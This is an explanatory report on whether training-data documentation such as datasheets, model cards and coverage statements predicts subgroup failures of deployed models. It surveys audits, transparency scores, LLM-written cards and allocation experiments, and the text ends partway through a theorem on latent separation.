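# Does training data documentation predict where deployed AI models fail?

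## What do coverage statements say, and what would it mean for them to predict failure?

Training data documentation is the account that developers publish of the data behind a machine-learning model: what the data consists of, who appears in it, where it came from and how people labelled it. Because such a model learns from examples, a speech recogniser trained almost entirely on recordings of Americans may do badly with Scottish speakers, and a skin-disease classifier trained on photographs of pale patients may miss disease on dark skin. Many documents therefore include a coverage statement, which lists the places or groups of people in the data and how much of the data comes from each. Readers commonly treat this statement as a forecast, expecting the model to fail where coverage is thin and to work where it is good.

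### The documentation formats

Before 2018, machine learning had no standard way to document a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed one from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset answer questions about its purpose, contents, collection, labelling and intended uses. Two of the questions are directly about coverage. One is whether the data is a representative sample of a larger set, with geographic coverage as the example. The other is which subgroups the dataset identifies, such as by age or sex, and in what proportions.

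Bender and Friedman (2018) made a similar proposal for language data in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*. Their schema covers the speakers' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status, the time and place of the speech, and similar details about the people who labelled it. They want the language variety described as specifically as "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California".

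In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed documentation for finished models rather than datasets. A model card describes a model's intended use, training data, test results and known limitations in one or two pages. Its main part is a disaggregated evaluation, which reports test results for each subgroup separately instead of one average, and where possible for combinations such as older women. Mitchell and colleagues ask for less information about training data, and when it is proprietary, they accept basic details of how it divides among groups.

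Later formats extend these designs. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) presents one such format, the Data Card, and reports lessons from more than 20 of them in use. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) points out that the older formats encourage subgroup reporting but do not systematically cover things that change a generative system's results, such as the wording of prompts or the system's policy on refusing requests.

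Nobody designed this documentation to predict failures. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset makers to reflect on their choices and users to pick suitable data, and they expressly do not offer datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains. Little testing has followed. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed frameworks and found that only eight came with empirical evidence about their use. Far more often, the proposers had filled in their own form for an example dataset or model, which shows little more than that the form can be completed.

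### What the documents contain

Hugging Face's *Whisper* model card includes a typical coverage statement. Whisper is a family of speech recognisers that OpenAI released in 2022, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, copied parts of the card from OpenAI's original. The training data is 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. About 65% is English audio with English transcripts, 18% is non-English audio with English transcripts, and 17% is non-English audio with transcripts in the same language. The non-English part covers 98 languages.

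These figures are counts and shares, which such documents mix with three other kinds of content: places of collection, written warnings about limitations, and test results by subgroup.

The example datasheet that Gebru and colleagues wrote for Labeled Faces in the Wild has the first three. The dataset is a 2007 collection of 13,233 photographs of people in online news stories. Men make up 77.5% of the subjects, White people 83.5% and people aged 20 or under 1.57%. The original collectors did not record these traits; a later study paid crowd workers to judge them from the pictures. Gebru and colleagues know only that the photographs came from news articles, which may cover a limited set of locations. They also warn that the set has very few young people and few pictures in poor light, and that nobody should use it for high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement. A reader can learn from the datasheet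 that teenagers are rare in the data, but not how often a particular face recogniser fails on them, which a datasheet for a dataset isn't meant to report.

Statements of shares and places describe what went into a model, and a warning records what its makers expect or have noticed. A disaggregated evaluation measures the model itself. The model card that Mitchell and colleagues wrote for Perspective, a tool that scores online comments for toxicity, shows the difference. Under training data, it lists comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, with no breakdown by the groups those comments mention. Nobody could tell from that entry which groups the tool would treat badly. The test results on the same card show that the first version performed poorly on sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", which agreed with what some users had found. But the card also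 covers the tool's fifth version, so it was written after the problem was known. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a forecast that came true.

Warnings vary widely in how useful they are to readers. Hugging Face cautions that Whisper is less accurate in languages with less training data, and that its accuracy differs across accents and dialects. A reader who can find the hours of training data for each language can use the first warning to rank languages by expected accuracy. The second warning is harder to use because Hugging Face doesn't name any accents.

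Documents are often incomplete as well. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined ten real cards and found information on data and results throughout, but little on the factors that influence a model's accuracy.

Coverage statements can also describe test data, which Bender and Friedman distinguish from training data. The make-up of the training data affects how a system behaves in use, while the make-up of the test data limits what anyone can measure. If a test set has no speakers over 70, the developer has no result for them.

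### The inference and a fair test of it

The reasoning behind the forecast is plausible. Gebru and colleagues begin by claiming that a model is unlikely to perform well in a setting that does not match its training or evaluation data. Bender and Friedman cite studies which found that speech recognisers and grammatical taggers work better for speakers who resemble those in the training data.

Readers, however, usually conclude two things from a coverage statement. They conclude that a model will perform worse for a group with thin coverage, and that it is safe to use for a group with good coverage. The claim that a mismatch makes good performance unlikely supports only the first conclusion. It does not imply that a match makes good performance likely, because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to who was in the data. Yet a hospital or regulator that is reassured by a document is relying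 on the second conclusion.

A fair test of either conclusion requires a forecast based on the document alone, without help from later results. The tester has to decide in advance how small a share of the data counts as thin coverage and how large an error counts as failure, because choosing the cut-offs afterwards can make almost any document seem to have predicted the failures. Some documents don't contain enough information for such a forecast. For a later Whisper model, Hugging Face reports a total of 5 million hours of training audio but no shares by language. It repeats that accuracy in a language tracks the amount of training data in that language, but without the shares, readers can't use this rule to predict which languages the model will handle badly.

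The forecast also has to name subgroups or places. "Performance may vary across demographic groups" is true of nearly every model and cannot turn out wrong.

Finally, it has to beat a simple baseline. Suppose a model serves ten subgroups and its card marks four of them as thinly covered. In use, the model fails for three of the ten, including two of the four marked.

| | Model failed | Model worked | Total |
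|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as thinly covered | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Not marked | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

A reader who trusted the card would have caught 2 of the 3 failures, and 2 of the 4 warnings would have been right. The model failed on 3 of the 10 subgroups (the base rate), so a warning that is right half the time carries some information. Both the share of failures caught and the share of correct warnings matter, because warnings on all ten subgroups would cover every failure but be right only 30% of the time.

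Of the 6 unmarked subgroups, 5 were fine, compared with 7 of all 10, so knowing that a subgroup was unmarked also improved the prediction. The sixth unmarked subgroup was not fine, and its members had no warning.

This record is not very impressive with only ten subgroups. There are 210 ways to pick four subgroups out of ten, and 70 of them include at least two of the three failures, so someone marking the card at random would do at least as well one time in three. A convincing result needs more subgroups, or the same pattern across many models.

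Blind marking is also an easy baseline to beat. A harder one is the guess of an informed person who has never read the card. That person would probably predict failures on dark skin and non-native accents anyway, and if the card only reproduces that guess, it adds nothing to the prediction.

### Measures of performance

Studies of subgroup failure mostly report one of three measures. Speech researchers use word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If someone speaks 20 words and the transcript has two wrong, one missing and one added, the rate is 4/20, or 20%. Hugging Face's card for a small English-only version of Whisper lists rates of about 3% on LibriSpeech, a set of clearly read audiobooks, and about 18% on AMI, a set of recorded meetings. Both sets are in English, by far the best-covered language, so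 the language shares would not predict this nearly sixfold difference.

For classifiers, plain accuracy is misleading when one class is much more common than the others. If 90 of 100 skin lesions are harmless and 10 are cancers, a program that labels them all harmless is 90% accurate but detects no cancers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, here (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, which is what tossing a coin would score on average.

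Many medical classifiers produce a score instead of a verdict. Researchers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, for these classifiers. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It does not depend on where a clinic sets its cut-off. If the model's scores run lower overall in one subgroup than in another, a single cut-off will miss more of that subgroup's cancers, even when both subgroups have the same AUROC.

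### Three grades of evidence

Researchers can take any of these measures in three settings, some of which give better evidence about a product that people rely on. The weakest evidence is a benchmark gap, a difference between subgroups on a fixed test set. A drop in external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a source not used to build it, is stronger evidence. The evidence that matters most is deployed failure, meaning markedly worse performance or a harmful error in real use.

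Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out exactly what a benchmark score supports. The score is an average error over the n cases in the test set:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's output on case i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. People want to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over infinitely many new cases. The score is a sound estimate of R(f) if the test data is independent of the model, the cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, and there are enough of them.

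The condition about numbers is harder to meet for subgroups. Labeled Faces in the Wild has roughly 200 photographs of people aged 20 or under. If a classifier errs on 10% of 200 test images, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so an apparent gap between that group and another may be noise.

The condition about a single distribution may not hold in real use, since a new clinic has different cameras, different patients and a different mix of diseases. Distribution shift is the term for such a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that even a mild shift can sharply reduce performance. A benchmark gap between light and dark skin could therefore widen, shrink or reverse in the new clinic.

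External validation addresses part of this problem by testing the model on data from another source. It still covers only the sources that someone thought to collect, and it often consists of running the model on stored records, which doesn't test how clinicians use the output and act on it. *Reality Check* (2025) calls the same omission arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarks.

Studies that compare test results with performance in use suggest that the two can differ widely. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) analyses 28 documented deployments of generative AI in education, healthcare and software engineering, and reports that systems with strong benchmark results often failed to be reliably useful. Those cases concern general usefulness rather than the treatment of particular subgroups, so they help show whether test results carry over to use but don't address coverage. Research on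 the reuse of published models, cited in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), also finds a significant gap between the performance providers claim and what others get in independent deployments.

Benchmark evidence and a deployment study may each be sound without one supporting the other. Reynolds (2026) works through such a case from legal research in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*.

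Accuracy gaps on test sets don't always correspond to harm in deployment. A skin classifier's balanced accuracy might be ten points lower on dark skin, yet the gap may harm no one in a clinic where a dermatologist examines every patient regardless of the output. Another classifier might show no gap on any test set but miss cancers among dark-skinned patients at one practice because the lamp in the examination room is too dim for the camera.

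## How often do the documents state coverage, and are the statements accurate?

A document can predict a failure only if it includes an accurate coverage statement. Several research teams have audited model and dataset documents in bulk, but nearly always to check whether a section exists or a field is filled in. Far fewer have compared the contents with the data.

### Model cards and dataset cards

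The best-known count of model cards is now dated. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 and found a card in 32,111 of them (43%). Software searched each card for keywords that mark the standard sections, then sorted the sentences in four of those sections by topic.

The figures from Liang and colleagues, who did not count coverage statements directly, give a rough upper limit on the share of cards that contain them. Multiplying the share of cards that have a section by the share of those sections that mention a topic gives the share of all cards that mention the topic in that section.

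| Topic, and the section it belongs to | Cards with the section | Sections that mention the topic | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (Training) | 74.3% | 32.7% | 24% |
| Limits of the data (Limitations) | 17.4% | 30.1% | 5% |
| Test results (Evaluation) | 15.4% | 26.9% | 4% |

About a quarter of the cards described the training data in their training section. This figure overstates how many stated the data's coverage, because descriptions of dataset size and of processing steps, such as converting text to lower case, also counted. The test results were little help in assessing subgroups because they mostly gave one average for a whole test set.

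This limits how many failures a reader could predict. If failures are as common in models without a description of the data as in models with one, a perfect reader of these 32,111 cards could have predicted at most about a quarter of the failures.

The limit is approximate because a keyword search misses information under unusual headings, which are common. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in a later sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, including 38 for training alone.

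Popular models have better documents. In 2022, models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, and among the 100 most downloaded of these, 39% of the cards had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, found cards for 993 of the 1,000 most popular models on the site, so having a card no longer distinguishes one popular model from another. But many of the cards are short, and only 231 of the 926 in English had at least 1,000 words of description.

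Dataset cards should be a better place to look for coverage, since they describe the data itself. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a card with any text, though these datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% of cards had content in all five sections that Hugging Face suggests, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads.

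A card with all five sections may still have no coverage statement. The suggested template has fields for the languages in the data, its source and its known biases, but none for the amount of data from each country or group of people. The section for biases and limitations was the shortest, at 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards. Yang and colleagues quote a warning from a speech dataset that the percentage of female speakers is "mostly lower than 50% across languages". A reader can't tell whether women make up 49% of the speakers or 5%, and the two would lead to very different forecasts.

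The studies from 2025 are much smaller, but the pattern is similar. Mamirov and colleagues read 100 cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture and the measures used to evaluate it. About 60% mentioned bias and fairness, often only superficially.

Puhlfürß and colleagues' selection of ten model cards should have favoured good documentation, because earlier studies had praised five of them and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten discussed their data or results, but none explained where, how and when the developers had obtained the training data, and there was almost nothing on fairness. Ten cards are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a card can discuss its data at some length without giving readers any basis for predicting which regions a model will fail in.

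Medical research has had the same gap, in a field where the relevant subgroups are obvious. In *Lack of Transparency and Potential Bias in Artificial Intelligence Data Sets and Algorithms* (2021), Daneshjou, Smith and colleagues reviewed 70 studies that developed or tested AI for skin disease, using about 1.07 million images in total. Only 14 studies described the ethnicity or race of patients in at least one of their datasets, and only 7 gave any information about skin tone. For the other 63, nobody could have worked out from the paper whether dark skin was thinly covered. Outsiders couldn't look for themselves in most cases either, because only about 24% of the images were public. (Public summaries of AI medical devices cleared in the United States often omit patient demographics too.)

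Some of those 63 studies may have had plenty of images of dark skin without recording it, so a missing statement is not evidence of thin coverage. Treating every undocumented group as a risk is a sensible way to decide what to test. Used as a forecast, though, it would flag nearly every group for nearly every model, so it would predict failures no better than the base rate.

### The leading developers

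The companies behind the most widely used models disclose very little about training data, even though they have more staff to write documentation than a hobbyist on Hugging Face. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a piece of information about a company's flagship model or how the company builds and distributes it, and the company earns one point for disclosing it.

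Five indicators concern the properties of the training data:

- its size
- its mix of languages
- its mix of domains, or kinds of content
- whether a third party has direct access to it
- whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to replicate the data.

Companies earned 15% of these points on average, the lowest figure for any topic in the index, and eight of the thirteen earned none. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each got one point, for size. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got two, and IBM got all five. Since one of Writer's points was also for size, at most two of the thirteen companies disclosed the mix of languages.

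Language is the closest the index comes to coverage in the sense used here. None of the 100 indicators is about the countries or demographic groups in the training data, so IBM's full marks don't show that IBM states either. A company that published a country breakdown would get no point for it.

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the method changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. They also received reports from 7 companies instead of 14, so they had to search for the other six companies' information themselves. But part of the decline reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used in training in 2024 but not in 2025.

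Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. That would explain why scores are generally low, but not why IBM could answer every question about its data and Midjourney could answer none.

Models with downloadable weights are not much better in this respect. In an August 2026 analysis, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Such releases are possible, since the report also describes a Swiss public consortium that published its national model with the data and training code. An outsider who has only the weights can test a model on any subgroup but can't count how many people from that subgroup were in the training set.

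Transparency scores also depend heavily on what the scorer asks for. Mamirov and colleagues used language models to search public sources and grade documents, and put xAI among the leading companies, at about 80%. Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 out of 100, with no points for data properties. The two teams graded different sets of models, but the difference in scores is probably due more to the weighting. In Mamirov and colleagues' scheme, nearly half of the points are for safety matters such as resistance to misuse. A description of the training dataset is worth 7 points in 100 and a bias evaluation 3. A developer could leave out both and still score 90, so a high transparency score doesn't guarantee that a coverage statement exists.

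### Statements that are true but vague

When developers do mention coverage, they often use a word like "diverse". In *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined how the makers of 135 image and text datasets used the term, and found that such claims often lack a clear definition or any check that the data fits it. A dataset might be diverse in its countries, camera types, skin tones or topics, so without a definition, a reader may mistake a claim about camera types for one about skin tones.

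Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy from measurement theory in the social sciences. Dataset makers first define what they mean by diversity, then choose something they can count to represent it, then check that the count is reliable and measures what they intended. For example, the makers of a skin photograph dataset could define diversity as a spread of skin tones, have several people rate each image on a fixed scale, and report how often the raters agree. Other people could then check the claim of diversity, though the results may be disappointing.

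An accurate count can also mislead. Suppose a datasheet correctly describes 10,000 photographs "from 60 countries", but two of those countries account for 4,500 each. The other 58 share the remaining 1,000, an average of about 17 each. A reader in one of those 58 countries would be wrong to assume that the dataset covers their country well, since 17 photographs are 0.17% of the data and could all come from one street.

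One simple correction is to report an effective number of countries. If pᵢ is the share of the data from country i, then

N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

The sum is the chance that two photographs drawn at random, with replacement, come from the same country. Here it is 2 × 0.45² plus a tiny amount for the other 58 countries, or about 0.405, so N is about 2.5. If all 60 countries had equal shares, N would be 60. An N of 2.5 describes this dataset much better than "60 countries" does. Forecasting for a particular country still requires that country's share.

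Dataset makers often don't know where an item came from and have to infer it, usually from the web address, the location in the uploader's profile, or the language. A web address ending in .de suggests Germany, but .com could be anywhere, and video sites all over the world use .tv, which belongs to Tuvalu. The profile location gives the wrong country for photographs a tourist took abroad. A page in Spanish may come from Mexico, Spain, the United States or many other places.

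The language shares reported for speech and text models have the same problem. A reader who learns that 65% of the training audio is English still can't tell how much of it is English as spoken in Lagos or Glasgow.

Inferred locations are usually incomplete too. If the makers can place only 20% of a million images, the published country mix describes 200,000 images, and the other 800,000 may be quite different. Images with a known location tend to come from people and services that record locations, and these people are not a random sample of photographers. A country profile that gives percentages without the number of unplaced images makes a guess about the whole set look like a count.

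### Statements that are wrong

Errors in coverage statements are hard to find because checking a statement requires the data or the original records. The audits of cards and companies described above measured disclosure, so a developer could have received the same credit for a false language breakdown as for a true one.

German Credit is one dataset whose documentation has been checked. It contains records of 1,000 borrowers from a German bank in the 1970s, and researchers have long used it to test whether algorithms treat men and women equally. One column combines sex and marital status in a numbered code, and the documentation's key to that code gives 690 men and 310 women. Grömping (2019), in *South German Credit Data*, consulted older German sources and found that the key was wrong.

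The code for the 310 people listed as women covers single men as well as women who are or have been married. Another 92 people, listed in the old key as married or widowed men, are single women. The sex of nearly a third of the borrowers therefore cannot be recovered, and the statement that the data is 31% female has no basis. Any study that used the column to compare error rates for men and women compared the wrong groups.

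*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveys more than 200 datasets used in fairness research and finds German Credit among the three most popular. It describes the field as having a documentation debt. For some datasets the information doesn't exist, and for others it is scattered over papers, web pages and old files, so few users find it. The German Credit correction is an example of scattered information, because people who download the data from the usual place, with the usual description, have no reason to look for a correction.

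It is a little alarming that this happened to researchers studying unequal treatment, with a dataset of only 1,000 rows, because 680,000 hours of audio is too much for anyone to check by hand.

Other errors arise when people assign the attributes, as when crowd workers judged the race and sex of people in Labeled Faces in the Wild. Skin tone labels in medical images also contain errors.

Documents about the same model can also contradict one another. Toma and colleagues found that the configuration file for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, gives a vocabulary of 250,880 entries, while the accompanying paper gives 250,680. That discrepancy would harm no one, but vocabulary size is one of the easiest facts to verify, much easier than the share of a training set that comes from rural clinics, for example.

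### Cards written by language models

Many cards are missing or thin, so several teams have tried using language models to write them. When Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, each card took a Hugging Face employee about 40 minutes. At that rate, writing cards for the roughly 43,000 models that lacked one in 2022 would have taken about 29,000 hours.

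Toma and colleagues tested the automatic approach on 48 models with long, well-kept cards. They removed each card, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files and any associated paper, and had it write a new card in the format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. They told Gemini to cite a source for every piece of information and to write "Insufficient information" where the files had none. The table shows how many of the 48 new cards had nothing in the fields that matter most for coverage.

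| Field | Empty in the original cards | Empty in the generated cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Processing of the training data | 20 | 7 |
| Results for each factor separately | 14 | 20 |
| Results for combinations of factors | 44 | 41 |

The generator was good at finding technical details that developers had put in a paper but left out of the card, such as how they had processed the data. It did worse than the developers at naming the training datasets, presumably because some developers had named them only in the card. It could report almost nothing about combinations of factors, such as older women, because in most cases no one had run or published the tests. This is the part of the card that would reveal a failure directly, and it was missing from over 90% of a sample that Toma and colleagues had picked for its quality.

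A filled field can also be wrong. A jury of language models found no factual errors in 26 of the 48 generated cards and between one and three faulty sections in each of the others. Toma and colleagues did not check the jury's findings by hand, so the count is approximate. Most of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, including wrong dataset sizes, and about 23% were plausible guesses. In one card, the generator inferred from a model's name which language it specialised in. The guess may well be right, since developers do name models after languages, but it would appear in the card as a statement about the model, and a reader could not tell it from a measured share of the training data.

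Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, made the difference between filling fields and adding facts measurable. They built 2,541 reference cards for models and datasets out of papers, code repositories and Hugging Face pages, then had ten language models write the same cards from the paper alone. They define completeness as

completeness = (fields filled in both the generated card and the reference) / (fields filled in the reference)

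Completeness measures only whether fields are filled, so three other language models rated the quality of the contents from 1 to 5. More complete documentation did not always rate higher. On model cards, Google's Gemma 3 27B filled 73% of the fields and got 3.94 for quality, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini filled only 22% and got 4.28.

All ten generators did worse on dataset cards than on model cards, because papers tend to describe a dataset only briefly, as something the experiments needed. Their average completeness was over 70% for fields such as model details and under 50% for ethical considerations and maintenance. Zhang and colleagues also found that when three language models drafted the reference cards, the drafts agreed especially closely on ethical considerations, mostly because there was so little evidence to write about. Comparing several models' answers may therefore fail to catch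 errors where evidence is scarce. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for a person to check.

The generators in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones probably make fewer errors when extracting information from their sources, such as wrong dataset sizes, but they still can't fill gaps in coverage if the source paper leaves out the information, such as how many of the patients had dark skin.

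To add that fact, someone has to go back to the data and count. Software can do some of the counting, for instance by identifying the language of each recording or estimating the skin tone in each photograph, but the result would be an estimate, and the card should also report its error rate. Most developers do not give outsiders access to their training data, so in practice the developer would have to do the counting.

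## Why does a subgroup's share of the training data sometimes matter and sometimes not?

An accurate coverage statement helps predict a model's accuracy for a subgroup only if that accuracy depends on the subgroup's share of the training data, called its allocation. Researchers can test this by training a model many times on datasets of equal size and changing only the allocation. In some of these experiments, accuracy for a subgroup rises steeply with its allocation. In others, a model works as well for a subgroup absent from its training data as for one that supplied all of it.

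### How error falls as data grows

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula that separates the effect of a subgroup's own data from the effect of everyone's. With simpler symbols than theirs, it is

error ≈ a·n_g^(−p) + b·n^(−q) + d

where n_g is the number of training examples from the subgroup and n is the number from everyone, so the allocation is n_g/n.

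The term a·n_g^(−p) is error that only the subgroup's own data can reduce. For example, a speech recogniser can learn Glaswegian vowels only from people who have them. The term b·n^(−q) is error that data from anyone can reduce, such as confusion over which words tend to follow each other in English. The exponents p and q set how quickly each term shrinks as data is added. If p is 0.5, four times as much subgroup data halves the first term. The constant d is error that more data can't reduce, perhaps because some recordings are too noisy for anyone to make out the words.

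Suppose a = b = 1, p = q = 0.5, d = 0.05 and n = 10,000. A subgroup with a 5% allocation has 500 examples, so its error is 1/√500 + 1/√10,000 + 0.05, or about 0.105. Raising the allocation to 20% cuts the error to about 0.082. If a is 0.1 instead of 1, because little about the subgroup is unique to it, the same increase barely reduces the error.

| Allocation | Error if a = 1 | Error if a = 0.1 |
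|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| 95% | 7.0% | 6.1% |

Both columns have the same allocations but different sensitivity to them, and a document includes only the allocations. Ranking subgroups by allocation can even give the wrong order of performance. In a hypothetical dataset with two subgroups, the one with a = 1 supplies 95% of the examples and the one with a = 0.1 supplies 5%. The error is 7.0% for the large subgroup and 6.4% for the small one, so a reader who expected the model to do worse on the small one would be wrong.

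Percentages are even less informative without the total number of examples. A subgroup with a = 1 and an allocation of 5% has an error of about 5.5% with a million examples, roughly half its error with 10,000.

Rolf and colleagues describe cases in which parts of the formula vanish. If developers train a separate model for each subgroup, data from other subgroups doesn't help and b is zero. If subgroup membership is irrelevant to the task and the model ignores it, a is zero and allocation has no effect. An intermediate case is a linear model in which two subgroups differ only in their average level. The model needs the subgroup's own data to estimate that one number and can learn everything else from the pooled data. The own-data term is then proportional to 1/n_g, so 100 examples reduce it to 1% of the unavoidable noise.

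Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets and found several of these patterns. For photographs of animals and vehicles, a subgroup's own data accounted for nearly all of the improvement. For book reviews, online course records and census data, the pooled data had more influence. In a set of skin lesion images, the error for patients aged 55 and over depended almost entirely on their own data, while the error for younger patients also fell as the total grew. The fitted error floor also varied. For a model that used census records to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, it was 16% for men and close to zero for women, although the estimate for women was imprecise.

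Average performance suffered most when a subgroup's share of the training data was very small. In the skin images, it fell noticeably when older patients supplied less than 20% of the data, and in the photographs, when animals supplied less than 10%. At shares between the extremes, it hardly changed. This gives some support to treating a very small share as a warning, but the cut-off differed between the two image sets, and the effect was much weaker in the other three datasets.

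A dataset that mirrors the population also doesn't necessarily give the best average accuracy. If a and p are the same for every subgroup, each subgroup's best share of the data is proportional to γ^(1/(p+1)), where γ is its share of the population. With two subgroups and p = 0.5, a subgroup that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the data, because an extra example reduces a small subgroup's error more than a large one's.

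The formula is better for reasoning about allocation than for forecasting, because its parameters are hard to estimate. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews and used it to recommend an allocation for a set of 40,000. Over ten repeats with different pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. The formula also assumes that extra data never hurts, but it sometimes does. In the skin image collection, 7,401 of the 16,965 training images came from one study and showed only harmless lesions. Leaving that study out of training raised AUROC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905.

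### Experiments that change only the allocation

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of sensitivity to allocation in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* They used three real datasets, one each for detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, identifying malignant skin lesions and recognising toxic online comments.

For each dataset, the researchers trained a starting model on a random sample, then divided the remaining data into two subgroups by some attribute, such as male and female. They built eleven new training sets of equal size, varying one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They then fine-tuned the starting model, or trained it further for the task, on each set. They repeated each run nine times with different random choices, and did the same for every available attribute and for a random split as a control.

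Alloula and colleagues measured sensitivity by fitting a straight line to balanced accuracy against the subgroup's share of the training data. Slopes ranged from 0, where the share made no difference, to 0.14, where balanced accuracy rose by 14 percentage points as the share went from none of the data to all of it. The table gives the average slope for the two subgroups in each pair, in percentage points, when the whole model was fine-tuned.

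| Dataset | Attribute | Gain from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 12.9 |
| Skin lesions | Place on the body | 8.2 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 5.8 |
| Skin lesions | Random split | −1.0 |
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white | −0.3 |
| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation | 9.4 |
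| Comments | Mentions race | 3.7 |
| Comments | Random split | 0.8 |

Even the attribute that defines a subgroup is a poor predictor of whether the subgroup's share matters. Changing the proportion of women and men in the training data made a difference of almost six points for skin lesions and practically none for chest X-rays, so a sentence such as "women make up 30% of the patients" would be a useful warning in documentation for the skin lesion data but of little use for the chest X-ray data.

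Alloula and colleagues then checked three common explanations for the differences. Under-representation is the closest to what a coverage statement reports. If it were the cause, subgroups that were rare in the starting model's data should gain most from a larger allocation. Across subgroups, the correlation between rarity and gain was near zero for X-rays and skin lesions. It was stronger for comments but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). For example, patients with support devices made up less than a quarter of the X-ray data, yet their results did not improve noticeably with a larger allocation.

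Another explanation is that subgroups with poor initial results should gain most. This held for X-rays and comments but not for skin lesions. A third is that gains should be largest where one class heavily outnumbers the other, which held only for comments. Both explanations have some value, but nobody could rely on either without knowing in advance which kind of dataset they had.

*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) reports similar results when data is added instead of exchanged. Using intensive care records from 12 American hospitals, the researchers trained a model on 1,000 patients from each hospital, then added 1,000 from another. They found no significant relationship between the change in an ethnic group's share of the training data and the change in accuracy for that group. Choosing the hospital with the most patients from the group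 didn't reliably help either. On average, the best choice of added hospital raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points and the worst lowered it by 4.1.

Those results are noisy, though. Each test used 400 patients. At one hospital where accuracy fell for the "Other" ethnic category, that category made up only about 5% of patients, or about 20 people per test. Tests this small could easily miss a modest benefit from better coverage.

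### Latent separation

Alloula and colleagues propose an explanation called the latent separation hypothesis. Before a neural network gives its answer, it converts each input into a list of numbers called a representation (1,024 numbers in their X-ray model). The final layer then draws a boundary between groups of representations, for example those of healthy and diseased patients. A boundary learned from men will also work for women if diseased men and diseased women have similar representations, but the model needs examples of both if their representations are far apart.

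An experiment with handwritten digits illustrates this. A model had to classify red and green digits as odd or even, a task for which colour is irrelevant. The representations of red and green digits overlapped about as much as those of two random groups, while those of digits below five and digits of five or more were about twice as far apart. A model fine-tuned on only one colour still handled the other, but when a model was fine-tuned on only one range of digits, its accuracy on the other range fell sharply. Both pairs of subgroups had equal shares of the original data, equal starting accuracy and equal numbers of odd and even digits, so none of the three usual explanations could account for the difference.

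The hypothesis comes with a theorem for the case where only the final layer changes. Let Z be the representation, Y the true class and A the subgroup, coded 0 or 1. The theorem measures separation by total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose that for each class y

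TV( P(Z | Y=y, A=1), P(Z | Y=y, A=0) ) ≤ ε

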